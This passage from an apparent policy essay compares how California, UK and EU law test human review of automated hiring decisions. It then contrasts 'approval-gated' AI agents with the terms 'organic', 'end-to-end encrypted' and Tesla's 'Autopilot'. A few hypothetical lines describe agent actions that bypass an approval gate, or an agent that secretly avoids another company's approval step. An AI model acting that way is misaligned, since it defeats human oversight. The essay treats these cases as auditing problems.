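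The CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), the first formal draft, was much broader. It would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that its output is a key factor in the decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The rules would still have applied to an employer whose manager spent an hour on each application, if the score remained a primary factor in the decision.

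Business groups objected. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the draft went beyond the agency's legal powers and that the right to opt out had to be limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. In April 2025 the agency's board told its staff to narrow the rules. The draft published in May replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace" and added the three conditions.

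Board chair Jennifer Urban said the agency had "really cut to the bone", as quoted in IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit, risk*. The agency expected the whole package of changes, which also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, to save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, according to the National Law Review. The cost of the ADMT rules alone was expected to fall by 83%.

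The CPPA explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use of the technology, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those elsewhere. It kept open the option of widening the definition later. The board adopted the rules in July 2025 without further substantive changes.

### What commenters wanted

The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises opposing objections to the May draft, along with the agency's replies. Some commenters found the test too vague and wanted to replace "relevant" information with "necessary" information, because a reviewer might find it impossible to examine everything relevant. The agency refused, but said that a reviewer doesn't have to examine "all" information.

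The same group suggested asking whether reviewers had the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, instead of requiring them to review each result. Under that test, the clerk could have qualified by completing a training course, regardless of what they did in the ten seconds before clicking.

Other commenters thought the test was too weak. They cited automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation too readily, and asked the CPPA to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The CPPA replied that the test already includes this, because a reviewer who must analyse an output must also devote the necessary time to it. However, the text of the rule doesn't mention time, and the agency hasn't specified how much is necessary.

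Another group warned that businesses would certify themselves as exempt after a person only glanced at a decision. They said companies had used the same strategy to avoid a New York City law on hiring software. The agency replied that its definition is a "clear performance-based standard" and that a business that wrongly treats itself as exempt breaks the law.

That answer is correct, but somebody still has to discover the violation. The employer is the first to judge whether its clerk passes. If it decides the clerk does, it doesn't have to send applicants the ADMT notice, so the people most likely to complain may never learn that a program scored them.

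Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* repeats an example that the campaign group TechEquity gave the board. According to a news report, doctors working for the health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and denied more than 300,000. On the agency's reading of "analyse", those doctors would probably fail the test. But the agency had removed insurance from its list of significant decisions, so a similar insurer might still avoid the rules.

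### A reason to add a person, or to pretend

A business that meets the test is exempt from the ADMT duties. National Law Review's *California Finalizes Groundbreaking Regulations on AI, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity* (2025) calls this the "human involvement" exception and says fairly senior staff will probably do the reviewing. Companies therefore have an incentive to hire capable reviewers, or simply to relabel an existing clerk as one.

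If a real review takes five minutes, reviewing 5,000 applications takes about 417 hours. Clicking through them at ten seconds each takes about 14 hours. If staff cost $30 an hour, the employer saves roughly $12,000 by having the clerk click through them.

The possible fine is much larger than the saving. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* gives a maximum of $2,633 for each unintentional violation in 2025 and 2026. If regulators counted every applicant as one violation, the maximum would be about $13 million, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying it would outweigh the saving. Regulators may impose far less, though, and they would need evidence of how the clerk worked, such as a log showing 5,000 confirmations at ten-second intervals.

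The employer can also acknowledge that it uses ADMT and carry out the duties, which can be fairly light for hiring. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. It would still have to give notice and explain its decisions.

According to the National Law Review, if a reviewer does not meet the test, the notice must describe what that person does. An applicant might learn, for example, that an employee confirms each score but has no authority to overrule it.

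Under other state laws, adding a person does less to exempt a decision from regulation. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes a Colorado law that covers technology used to "materially influence" an important decision, so an employer could remain covered even if a person made the final choice. Someone who receives an adverse decision may ask for meaningful human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The law's duties begin in January 2027, but a court order currently prevents the state from enforcing it.

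A separate California law on discipline and dismissal takes effect in July 2027. According to Mondaq's *California Just Expanded Regulation Of Workplace AI Beyond CCPA ADMT* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on an automated system must have a person corroborate its output. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. In a legal dispute, the employer has to prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the system. The law doesn't cover hiring, but under a similar rule the clerk's employer would struggle to prove compliance, because a click alone is very weak evidence that the clerk corroborated the output.

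### "Solely automated" decisions in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a more open test. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

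Early on, regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company avoid Article 22 by having a person click once. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that Article 22 can also cover decisions with limited human input, such as those a person rubber-stamps. Reviewers are supposed to check the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it.

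Courts have also examined whether a person's involvement was more than a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. In the same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An employer whose clerk follows the score almost every time would have to consider both rulings.

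### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Companies can now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

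The new law also defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the draft requires human involvement to be active and not tokenistic. It lists several criteria, including that reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The draft doesn't present the list as complete, so an organisation that meets every criterion could still fall short for an unlisted reason, which cannot happen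 under California's test.

The draft also rejects the argument that people are involved because they designed the system. Design happens before any real decision, so in the ICO's view it can't directly influence a particular outcome. The same reasoning seems to count against standing approvals. If a manager lets a hiring agent use its "reject applicant" tool for the rest of the day, the approval comes before the agent has judged most of the applicants. However, the ICO has not applied its reasoning to this case, and it treats a system that only applies a fixed human rule differently. If the manager wrote "reject anyone without a forklift licence", the software might not be making a decision of its own.

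The draft was probably still not final in late 2026. Consultation closed on 29 May, and in August Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that the ICO expected to publish the final version that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still calls its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

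### Employers who thought a person was deciding

Along with the draft, the ICO published a report on recruitment, based on discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many employers described their tools as support for human decisions. According to Inside Privacy's summary, there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, and the tools were making decisions that significantly affected candidates.

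Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's main conclusion that many employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The employers took part voluntarily, so the ICO's report can't show how common this is across the country. Employers with something to hide would also be less likely to volunteer, which suggests that the employers' confusion is at least partly honest.

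The finding also casts doubt on official statistics about automated decision-making. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported using it in 2024. The update notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and suggests that reported use is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But the recruitment report found that employers described their systems this way when no person was meaningfully involved. If other businesses make the same mistake, the true figure is higher than 1%.

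In another survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The warehouse employer could truthfully count itself among the 84%, because its clerk looks at each score and a "check" can take ten seconds or an hour.

Employers may also overlook decisions that no person sees. Suppose the program ranks the 5,000 applicants and a manager carefully interviews the top 50. The program has rejected the other 4,950 without anyone looking at them, even though the employer could truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired. California's CPPA faced a version of this problem when commenters asked it to exempt software that recruiters use to search applications for particular terms. It refused because a business could use such a search to make a significant decision without human involvement.

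### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses whether people can oversee a system at all, whereas the GDPR addresses how a company reached a particular decision. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

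- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act thus divides responsibility between the software company and the employer, much as Passi and Singh do.

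Article 14 is mostly open-ended but contains one precise rule. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some uses such as policing and border control. European technical standards are supposed to supply the detail for everything else.

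These duties do not apply to the warehouse employer yet, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for systems such as recruitment software to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028.

### The ten-second click under each test

The clerk's click would probably fail in all three places, but with quite different consequences.

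| | California | UK | EU: GDPR Article 22 | EU: AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What matters | Knowledge, analysis and authority | Whether involvement was meaningful | Whether the decision was solely automated in substance | Whether people can oversee the system effectively |
| Likely result | Fails, because the clerk analysed no other relevant information | Not meaningful | Solely automated | Can't be judged from the click alone |
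| Consequence | Notice and explanation, and an opt-out unless an exception applies | Information, a chance to comment and contest, and human intervention | Unlawful unless the contract, legal or consent exception applies | From December 2027, the provider must fix a design that prevents effective oversight |
| Who must comply | The employer | The employer | The employer | The software's provider |

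The law firm Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) makes the same contrast between the UK and the EU, where fully automated hiring decisions remain much more restricted. The same clerk could therefore leave a London employer with some extra letters to send to applicants and a Paris employer with thousands of unlawful decisions.

A ten-second review may be enough. Suppose a job legally requires a forklift licence, the program recommends rejecting an applicant because they have none, and the clerk opens the application form and sees "Licence: no". If the clerk is free to decide otherwise, this review could pass California's test, because the clerk has checked the output against the one fact that settles the matter. It might well count as meaningful human involvement in the UK and the EU too.

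A rule that every review must last at least a minute would reject this sensible decision, but accept one from a clerk who stared at the score for 60 seconds, read nothing else and clicked "confirm". Review time is still useful evidence when the decision is complicated.

### Precise rules and open standards

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his account, lawmakers who write a rule decide in advance what is allowed, while those who write a standard leave part of that decision until after people have acted. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, but a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard because a court must decide later what was excessive.

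Rules cost more to write than standards because somebody has to investigate and settle the details beforehand. Standards cost more to apply, since each person has to predict how a court will interpret them, often with paid advice, and the court then has to settle the details itself. Which is cheaper therefore depends heavily on how often the law is applied. If a precise rule costs $5 million more to write but saves each business $1,000 in legal advice, it is cheaper overall when more than 5,000 businesses have to follow it, and wasteful when only a few hundred do.

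California's rules took more than two years to write. The CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* dates the first invitation for comments to February 2023 and adoption to July 2025. According to Consumer Watchdog, 70 entities submitted 575 pages of comments in the final round alone, though these covered the whole package of rules. The UK Parliament chose the word "meaningful" and left the work of specifying it to later stages. The ICO has since drafted guidance, run a consultation and begun a code of practice, but each employer still has to judge whether its own reviewers meet the standard.

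The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. California's list is closed, but "analyse" and "relevant" are open to interpretation, and the agency left the question of time to be decided case by case. UK law lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement is or isn't meaningful, so they could add precise rules once they know more about how companies behave.

Waiting to write detailed rules for a new technology has some advantages. A regulator that wrote one in 2023 would have been thinking more about chatbots than agents, and might have prescribed a confirmation prompt before anyone had measured how often people click through them. But companies have to guess in the meantime, and many of the employers in the ICO's report seem to have guessed wrong.

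Kaplow's argument supports using a rule when the same question comes up very often and has the same answer each time, such as whether software holds an action until somebody responds. A standard is better suited to judging whether a reviewer gave an application enough thought, because that depends on the job, the applicant and the evidence. California's test combines a rule and a standard fairly well for the reviewer. It fixes what the person must know, do and have authority over, but leaves open how long the work should take.

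### Most tool calls fall outside these laws

These tests mostly govern decisions about people, and most of an AI agent's tool calls are not significant decisions about anyone. An agent that deletes duplicate customer records, runs a shell command or sends 50 marketing emails can do a lot of damage without making a decision about employment, housing or credit. Other laws, such as those on data security, may apply to it, but these tests generally don't. Article 14 covers a little more than the other tests because high-risk systems include safety components in infrastructure such as electricity supply, but they don't include ordinary coding agents or email tools.

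One commenter worried that California's definition would cover agents that automate routine business functions. The CPPA replied that its ADMT rules apply to the extent a business uses such tools to make a significant decision about a consumer. The rules' scope therefore depends on the effect of an action rather than the kind of software. If an agent changes an applicant's status from "under review" to "rejected", the law may require notice, an explanation or a person's involvement, even though the tool call may look like any other database update.

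A vendor that sells an agent for general office work can't tell in advance which of its customers' tool calls will have such effects. It also can't promise that its approval prompt satisfies the California or UK test, because both tests depend on what the customer's reviewer knows and does. At most, it can supply the relevant information, hold the action until the reviewer answers, and record the decision.

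In May 2026 the ICO (2026) listed "dedicated guidance on agentic AI" among its work for the following year. As a data protection regulator, it can clarify when an agent's use of personal information needs a person's involvement, but the deletion of a company's source code would normally fall outside its remit.

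## "Organic", "end-to-end encrypted" and "Autopilot": how three other terms fared

Laws on automated decisions cover few of an agent's tool calls, so vendors and buyers will have to agree on most of what "approval-gated" means. Sellers in other markets have also relied on terms whose accuracy buyers can't easily check. In the United States, Congress gave "organic" a legal definition backed by inspectors. Cryptographers broadly agreed on what "end-to-end encrypted" means without any law. Car engineers defined how much of the driving a machine does, but Tesla chose product names, such as "Autopilot", that suggested something else.

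### "Organic": a legal definition with inspectors

"Organic" on a food label is a claim about how the food was farmed, mainly that the farm avoided most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers. It doesn't mean the food is healthier or free of pesticide residue, since some pesticide may drift over from a neighbour's field. "Approval-gated" is also a claim about a process. It means that someone had to approve an action, such as deleting records, before the agent took it, but not that the action was a good idea.

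Economists use organic food as an example of a credence good because a shopper can't tell whether a carrot is organic by looking at it or eating it. A laboratory can find some banned pesticides, but it can't reliably reconstruct what the farmer did all year.

In the 1970s and 1980s, farmers' groups and individual states wrote their own definitions of "organic". These definitions differed on, for example, how long a field had to go without banned chemicals before its crops counted as organic, and many states had no definition. A company that bought ingredients in several states could meet one definition but not another.

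Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990, partly to assure consumers that organic products met a consistent standard. The Act left the details to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which published the final national rules in December 2000 and put them fully into effect in October 2002, twelve years after the Act passed.

The definition of "organic" could also have been weaker than the private ones it replaced. The department's first draft, in December 1997, did not rule out genetically engineered crops, irradiation or sewage sludge used as fertiliser. The department excluded all three under public pressure, after receiving more than 275,000 comments. By contrast, business objections narrowed California's rules on automated decisions.

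Under the final rules, a field must be free of banned substances for three years before a harvest counts as organic. The farm writes a plan that describes its fields, materials and records. A certifier, which may be a private company or a state agency, reviews the plan and sends an inspector at least once a year. The USDA accredits certifiers and can withdraw accreditation. Very small sellers don't need a certificate, but they still have to follow the farming rules.

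Farms choose and pay their own certifiers, which gives organic certification the same weakness as the earlier example of a lax auditor. Determined fraud can also get past an honest certifier. Randy Constant, a farmer in Missouri, ran the largest known organic fraud in the United States. According to the Department of Justice, he sold more than $142 million of grain between 2010 and 2017, and over 90% of what he sold as organic was not. Some of his fields were certified, which made the sales look plausible. In August 2019 a judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison.

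Inspectors can catch this kind of fraud without testing the crop, by comparing a farm's sales with what its certified land can produce. Suppose a farm has 100 certified hectares that each yield about eight tonnes of corn. If its invoices show sales of 5,000 tonnes of organic corn, at least 4,000 tonnes came from somewhere else.

The USDA's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which businesses have had to follow since 19 March 2024, makes such comparisons a routine part of inspections. It also brings most brokers and traders into the certification system and requires an electronic certificate for organic imports. Each year, certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5% of the farms and businesses they certify. If they chose at random and did only the minimum, about 60% of farms would go ten years without a surprise visit, so most checking still has to happen at the annual inspection.

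### "Natural": the same shelf, without the inspectors

The word "natural" often appears beside "organic" in shops, but the requirements for using it are much weaker. For meat and poultry, USDA policy allows the word if the product has no artificial ingredients and is only minimally processed. The policy doesn't cover how the animals lived, although a shopper may picture hens in a meadow.

For most other foods, the US Food and Drug Administration has an informal policy that "natural" means nothing artificial or synthetic has been added that people would not normally expect in the food. The policy doesn't address pesticides. In November 2015 the agency asked the public whether it should write a formal definition, and nearly a decade later it had not adopted one. No certifier visits the producer, so disputes often go to court, where the parties argue about what a reasonable shopper would take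 "natural" to mean.

"Human-in-the-loop" is currently much closer to "natural" than to "organic". Most people think the term means something good, and it has several official and technical uses, but no inspector checks any of them.

### What an organic inspector could teach an auditor of agents

Comparing quantities would work well for approval gates. If a mail server has sent 51 emails and the approval log contains one decision, the other 50 either went out under a standing approval or bypassed the gate. An auditor could find this in the two sets of records, without watching anyone work.

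A percentage threshold like the one for organic food would work badly for approval gates. A processed food can be labeled "organic" if at least 95% of its ingredients, excluding water and salt, are organic. A small share of other ingredients doesn't change the character of a breakfast cereal. But an approval gate could cover 95 of the 100 kinds of action an agent can take and still let it take the most harmful one, such as deleting a database, without approval. A definition of coverage would therefore have to name the actions that must require approval instead of setting a percentage.

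An annual inspection also reveals much less about a reviewer than about a farm. Soil, storage sheds and invoices change slowly, so one visit can tell an inspector a lot about a whole season. A reviewer may read every prompt in the morning and approve them without reading by late afternoon. The testers in Anthropic's study caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. An inspector who watched only the first hour would overestimate how careful the reviewer is, even if the reviewer made no effort to impress.

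### "End-to-end encrypted": an agreed meaning without a law

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipients' devices can unscramble it. Nobody else can read the content, "not even the platform provider", as the FTC said when it announced its case against the video-meeting company Zoom.

Whether a call is end-to-end encrypted depends on who has the keys. Zoom (2020) later explained that in a typical meeting, one of its servers generated a key and distributed it to the participants. The video was encrypted as it crossed the internet, but Zoom had the key needed to decrypt it.

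According to the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), Zoom had told users since at least June 2016 that they could secure all their meetings with end-to-end encryption. Few customers could have discovered otherwise. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Zoom had over 600,000 paying customers in the summer of 2019, most of them small businesses. Such businesses often have no information security specialist, so they rely on what sellers tell them.

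Experts could check Zoom's claim to offer end-to-end encryption, and they did so in spring 2020. On 31 March, The Intercept (2020) reported that Zoom was using its own definition of the term. The company's chief product officer apologised the next day in *The Facts Around Zoom and Encryption for Meetings/Webinars*, and admitted a discrepancy between "the commonly accepted definition" and Zoom's use of the phrase (Gal, 2020).

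Two days later, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published its tests of Zoom in *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020). The researchers joined meetings with the ordinary Zoom app and recorded the network traffic. They found an encryption key in the app's memory and used it to turn the recorded data back into watchable video. Then they intercepted the app's messages to Zoom and saw one of the company's servers deliver the key. The key was 128 bits long, although Zoom advertised 256 bits in its documentation. In one test between the United States and Canada, the key came from a server that appeared to be in Beijing.

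Gal wrote that when everyone used Zoom's own app and nobody recorded the meeting, the content stayed encrypted from the sending device to the receiving ones. In that sense the encryption did run from one end to the other. But the term was valuable because it meant that the company in the middle had no key, and Zoom had one. A vendor could similarly argue that its product is "approval-gated" because every action needs approval, even if another program gives that approval.

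### A definition that nobody finished writing down

Gal could refer to a commonly accepted definition of end-to-end encryption even though no official body had published one. In *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (2023), Mallory Knodel, Sofia Celi and two colleagues tried to supply one through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the organisation behind the technical meanings of MUST and SHOULD. They intended it for both ordinary users and the people who build such systems.

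Knodel and colleagues posted the first version of their draft definition of end-to-end encryption in February 2021, a few weeks after the Zoom case closed. In October 2022 a reviewer from the IETF's security area judged the draft ready, but reviewers from three other areas judged it not ready. The twelfth version expired in December 2023. The draft was back on a meeting agenda in March 2025, still unpublished, according to its document history on the IETF's website.

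The term survived without the document, probably because one question, who can obtain the keys, settles most disputes about it. "Approval-gated" raises several separate questions, including which actions wait for approval, who may give it and how long it lasts. Engineers could agree on the first and still disagree on the others, so the term's meaning seems less likely to settle without a formal definition.

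### How general deception law dealt with Zoom

The FTC acted against Zoom under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices of every kind, so it needed no encryption statute. It judged Zoom's claim of end-to-end encryption by the term's ordinary meaning. The agency announced a settlement in November 2020 after a 3–2 vote. It made the order final on 1 February 2021, as reported in Orrick's *FTC finalizes settlement with video conferencing company* (2021).

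Only one of the five counts depended on the meaning of "end-to-end". Two others concerned statements that anyone could check against the facts. Zoom advertised 256-bit encryption for its meetings but used 128-bit. It also promised to move recordings to secure storage "once the meeting has ended", but kept some unencrypted for up to 60 days.

The FTC's last two counts against Zoom concerned a confirmation prompt. Apple's Safari browser had begun asking users, "Do you want to allow this page to open 'zoom.us'?" before a link could launch the app. In July 2018 Zoom secretly installed software on 3.8 million Macs that skipped this question, and described the update as minor bug fixes. The software stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom, and could reinstall the app without asking. The FTC alleged that skipping the prompt was unfair because Zoom had not properly told users or replaced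 the prompt with another protection.

The agency treated the loss of the prompt as likely to cause substantial harm, even though many of those users would presumably have clicked "Allow" anyway. This is encouraging for buyers of approval gates, because a vendor whose agent secretly avoided another company's approval step might face a similar complaint. The reasoning wouldn't apply to a customer who knowingly turns the prompts off.

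Zoom had to set up a security programme, stop misrepresenting its security and submit to outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Zoom paid nothing, and the order didn't require it to tell customers about the false claim or let them out of their contracts. By then its user base had grown from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. Chopra, who dissented, thought deception had helped Zoom win those customers from honest competitors. The majority replied that stronger remedies would probably have required long litigation, and that many people used the service free or paid by the month.

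Chopra also wanted the FTC to restate its past decisions as clear rules, because breaking such a rule can trigger financial penalties. On this view, general law is enough to show that a claim was deceptive, but a written definition makes the deception more expensive. In October 2020, Zoom did launch a form of end-to-end encryption in which the meeting's host generates the keys and the company's servers never have access to them.

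In May 2026 Texas sued Meta, claiming that its chat service WhatsApp can access messages it describes as private, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections* (2026). Meta denies this. The National Law Review notes that under the state's consumer protection law, Texas has to prove that the company's public promises were materially misleading, not that anyone broke the encryption. If employees could read messages by some other route, perfect encryption would be no defence. Similarly, if a vendor promised human approval of every deletion but left another tool able to delete the same records, a perfect approval gate would be no defence.

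### What transfers from encryption to approval

The gate itself is software, so outsiders can examine it much as Citizen Lab examined Zoom, for example by connecting an MCP client to a dummy server. If security engineers agreed on what "approval-gated" requires, the FTC could probably treat a false claim as it treated Zoom's, without a new law.

Buyers who write their own contract terms don't have to wait for agreement on a definition. They can write "Every deletion waits for its own approval", which is as specific as "256-bit" is for encryption, and a test can prove it false.

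But a claim can be testable without anyone testing it. Zoom's claim stood for nearly four years and came under scrutiny only after the pandemic had made the company famous. A small vendor of agent tools may never attract a research group's attention.

Encryption also has an advantage over approval, which depends on the reviewer paying attention. If only the participants have the keys, a bored user gets the same protection as an alert one.

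### "Autopilot" and the levels of driving automation

Supervising a partly automated car is quite like supervising an AI agent. The machine does most of the work, usually well, but occasionally its supervisor has to prevent a disaster.

Tesla has sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Its website described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but both features needed an alert driver at all times. Buyers could find this out more easily than Zoom's customers could learn the truth about their encryption keys, because Tesla also published warnings. The company argued in a court filing, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing clear and repeated statements that it did not make the car autonomous.

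Engineers already had precise terms for the difference. SAE International, a professional body that writes vehicle standards, first published J3016 in 2014. The standard divides driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
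| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving under certain conditions | Stays ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under certain conditions, and copes if something fails | Needn't be ready to take over under those conditions |
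| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Is a passenger |

The largest change in the person's role comes between Levels 2 and 3. The driver has to notice danger at Level 2, but at Level 3 the system has to detect when the driver needs to take over and issue an alert. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, as Tesla sold them to drivers, were Level 2 features.

J3016 advises against the term "self-driving" because its meaning depends on unstated assumptions about what driving is. But the standard is voluntary and doesn't control what a company calls its products. It also describes the role assigned to the driver, not what the driver actually does. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the feature, so a Level 2 car remains Level 2 when its driver is asleep. Baum and Laux's definition of a person in the loop has the same limit. Several groups have proposed comparable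 levels for software agents.

### What drivers infer from a name

For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them each system's name but not its maker. Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Autopilot did not allow hands-free driving, but Cadillac's Super Cruise, one of the other four systems, did on some roads.

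The survey recorded the general public's first impressions and didn't observe anyone driving. A Tesla owner who had read the warnings might have known better. However, Tesla itself presented a poll in its defence in which roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Electrek is a trade news site that is very critical of Tesla's marketing. Although about two-thirds of buyers were not confused, a third is a lot if one confused driver can cause a fatal crash.

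Similar research on approval gates would be cheap. A researcher could show software buyers the phrase "approval-gated", describe an agent that sends 51 emails, and ask how many of the emails a person sees before they are sent. The answers would show whether buyers agree on a meaning that vendors could be held to.

### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) dates the first administrative complaint to July 2022, but the DMV dates its accusations to November 2023. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025.

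Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the judge as calling the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. "Autopilot" was not plainly false, since a pilot still has to watch over an aircraft's autopilot. But the judge placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead customers, because a reasonable person could conclude that the car didn't need constant attention.

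The DMV adopted these findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

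Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the California DMV announced on 17 February 2026 that it would not suspend the company's licence (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to reverse the DMV's false advertising ruling; heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* gives the case number as 26STCP00629. Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that customers were confused, and had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016.

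That delay counts against the regulator as well as in Tesla's favour. The engineering standard was available almost from the start, yet the finding came about eleven years after the name "Autopilot" appeared and nine years after "Full Self-Driving". The DMV could eventually act because it could threaten Tesla's licence. Nobody needs a licence to sell an AI agent, so a regulator would have to rely on general law, as the FTC did with Zoom.

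Buyers who tried to sue together have had less success. A group of Tesla owners in California claims that the company misrepresented whether its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the order that let thousands of them sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, and did not decide whether Tesla had misrepresented the hardware.

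The same difficulty could be greater with business software, since one customer may have read a web page and another may have relied on a conversation with a salesperson. A standard label on every copy of a product would make it easier to show that all buyers saw the same promise.

In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, even though the car had a human driver, and ordered the company to pay about $240 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026). A federal judge has since upheld the verdict, Electrek reports. A software vendor might likewise be held partly responsible for harm caused by an action that a customer's employee approved, although a lost database is less serious than a death and business contracts often limit what a vendor has to pay.

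### The same car under other names

Regulators elsewhere have got Tesla to change its names by other means. In China, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in March 2025, while it was waiting for approval to release the software. Tangermann reports in *Tesla Forced to Change Name of "Full Self-Driving" in China* that the company dropped "Autopilot" there too.

In Germany, a competition watchdog went to court to ban the name "Autopilot" as misleading, but Tesla reportedly won (Loveday, 2022, *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*). In October 2026, however, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. It was seeking approval across the EU, and Germany's transport ministry had called the old name "somewhat misleading", according to Engadget's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving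 in Europe*. After Tesla agreed to the change, the German minister said he would push for that approval.

The Indian Express' *Tesla renames 'Full Self-Driving' to 'Assisted Driving' in Europe* reports that Italian officials had worried the name "Full Self-Driving" would make drivers think the car was at SAE Level 3. J3016 let a regulator state exactly what was misleading about the name, though it couldn't stop Tesla from choosing it. Tesla still called the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US site.

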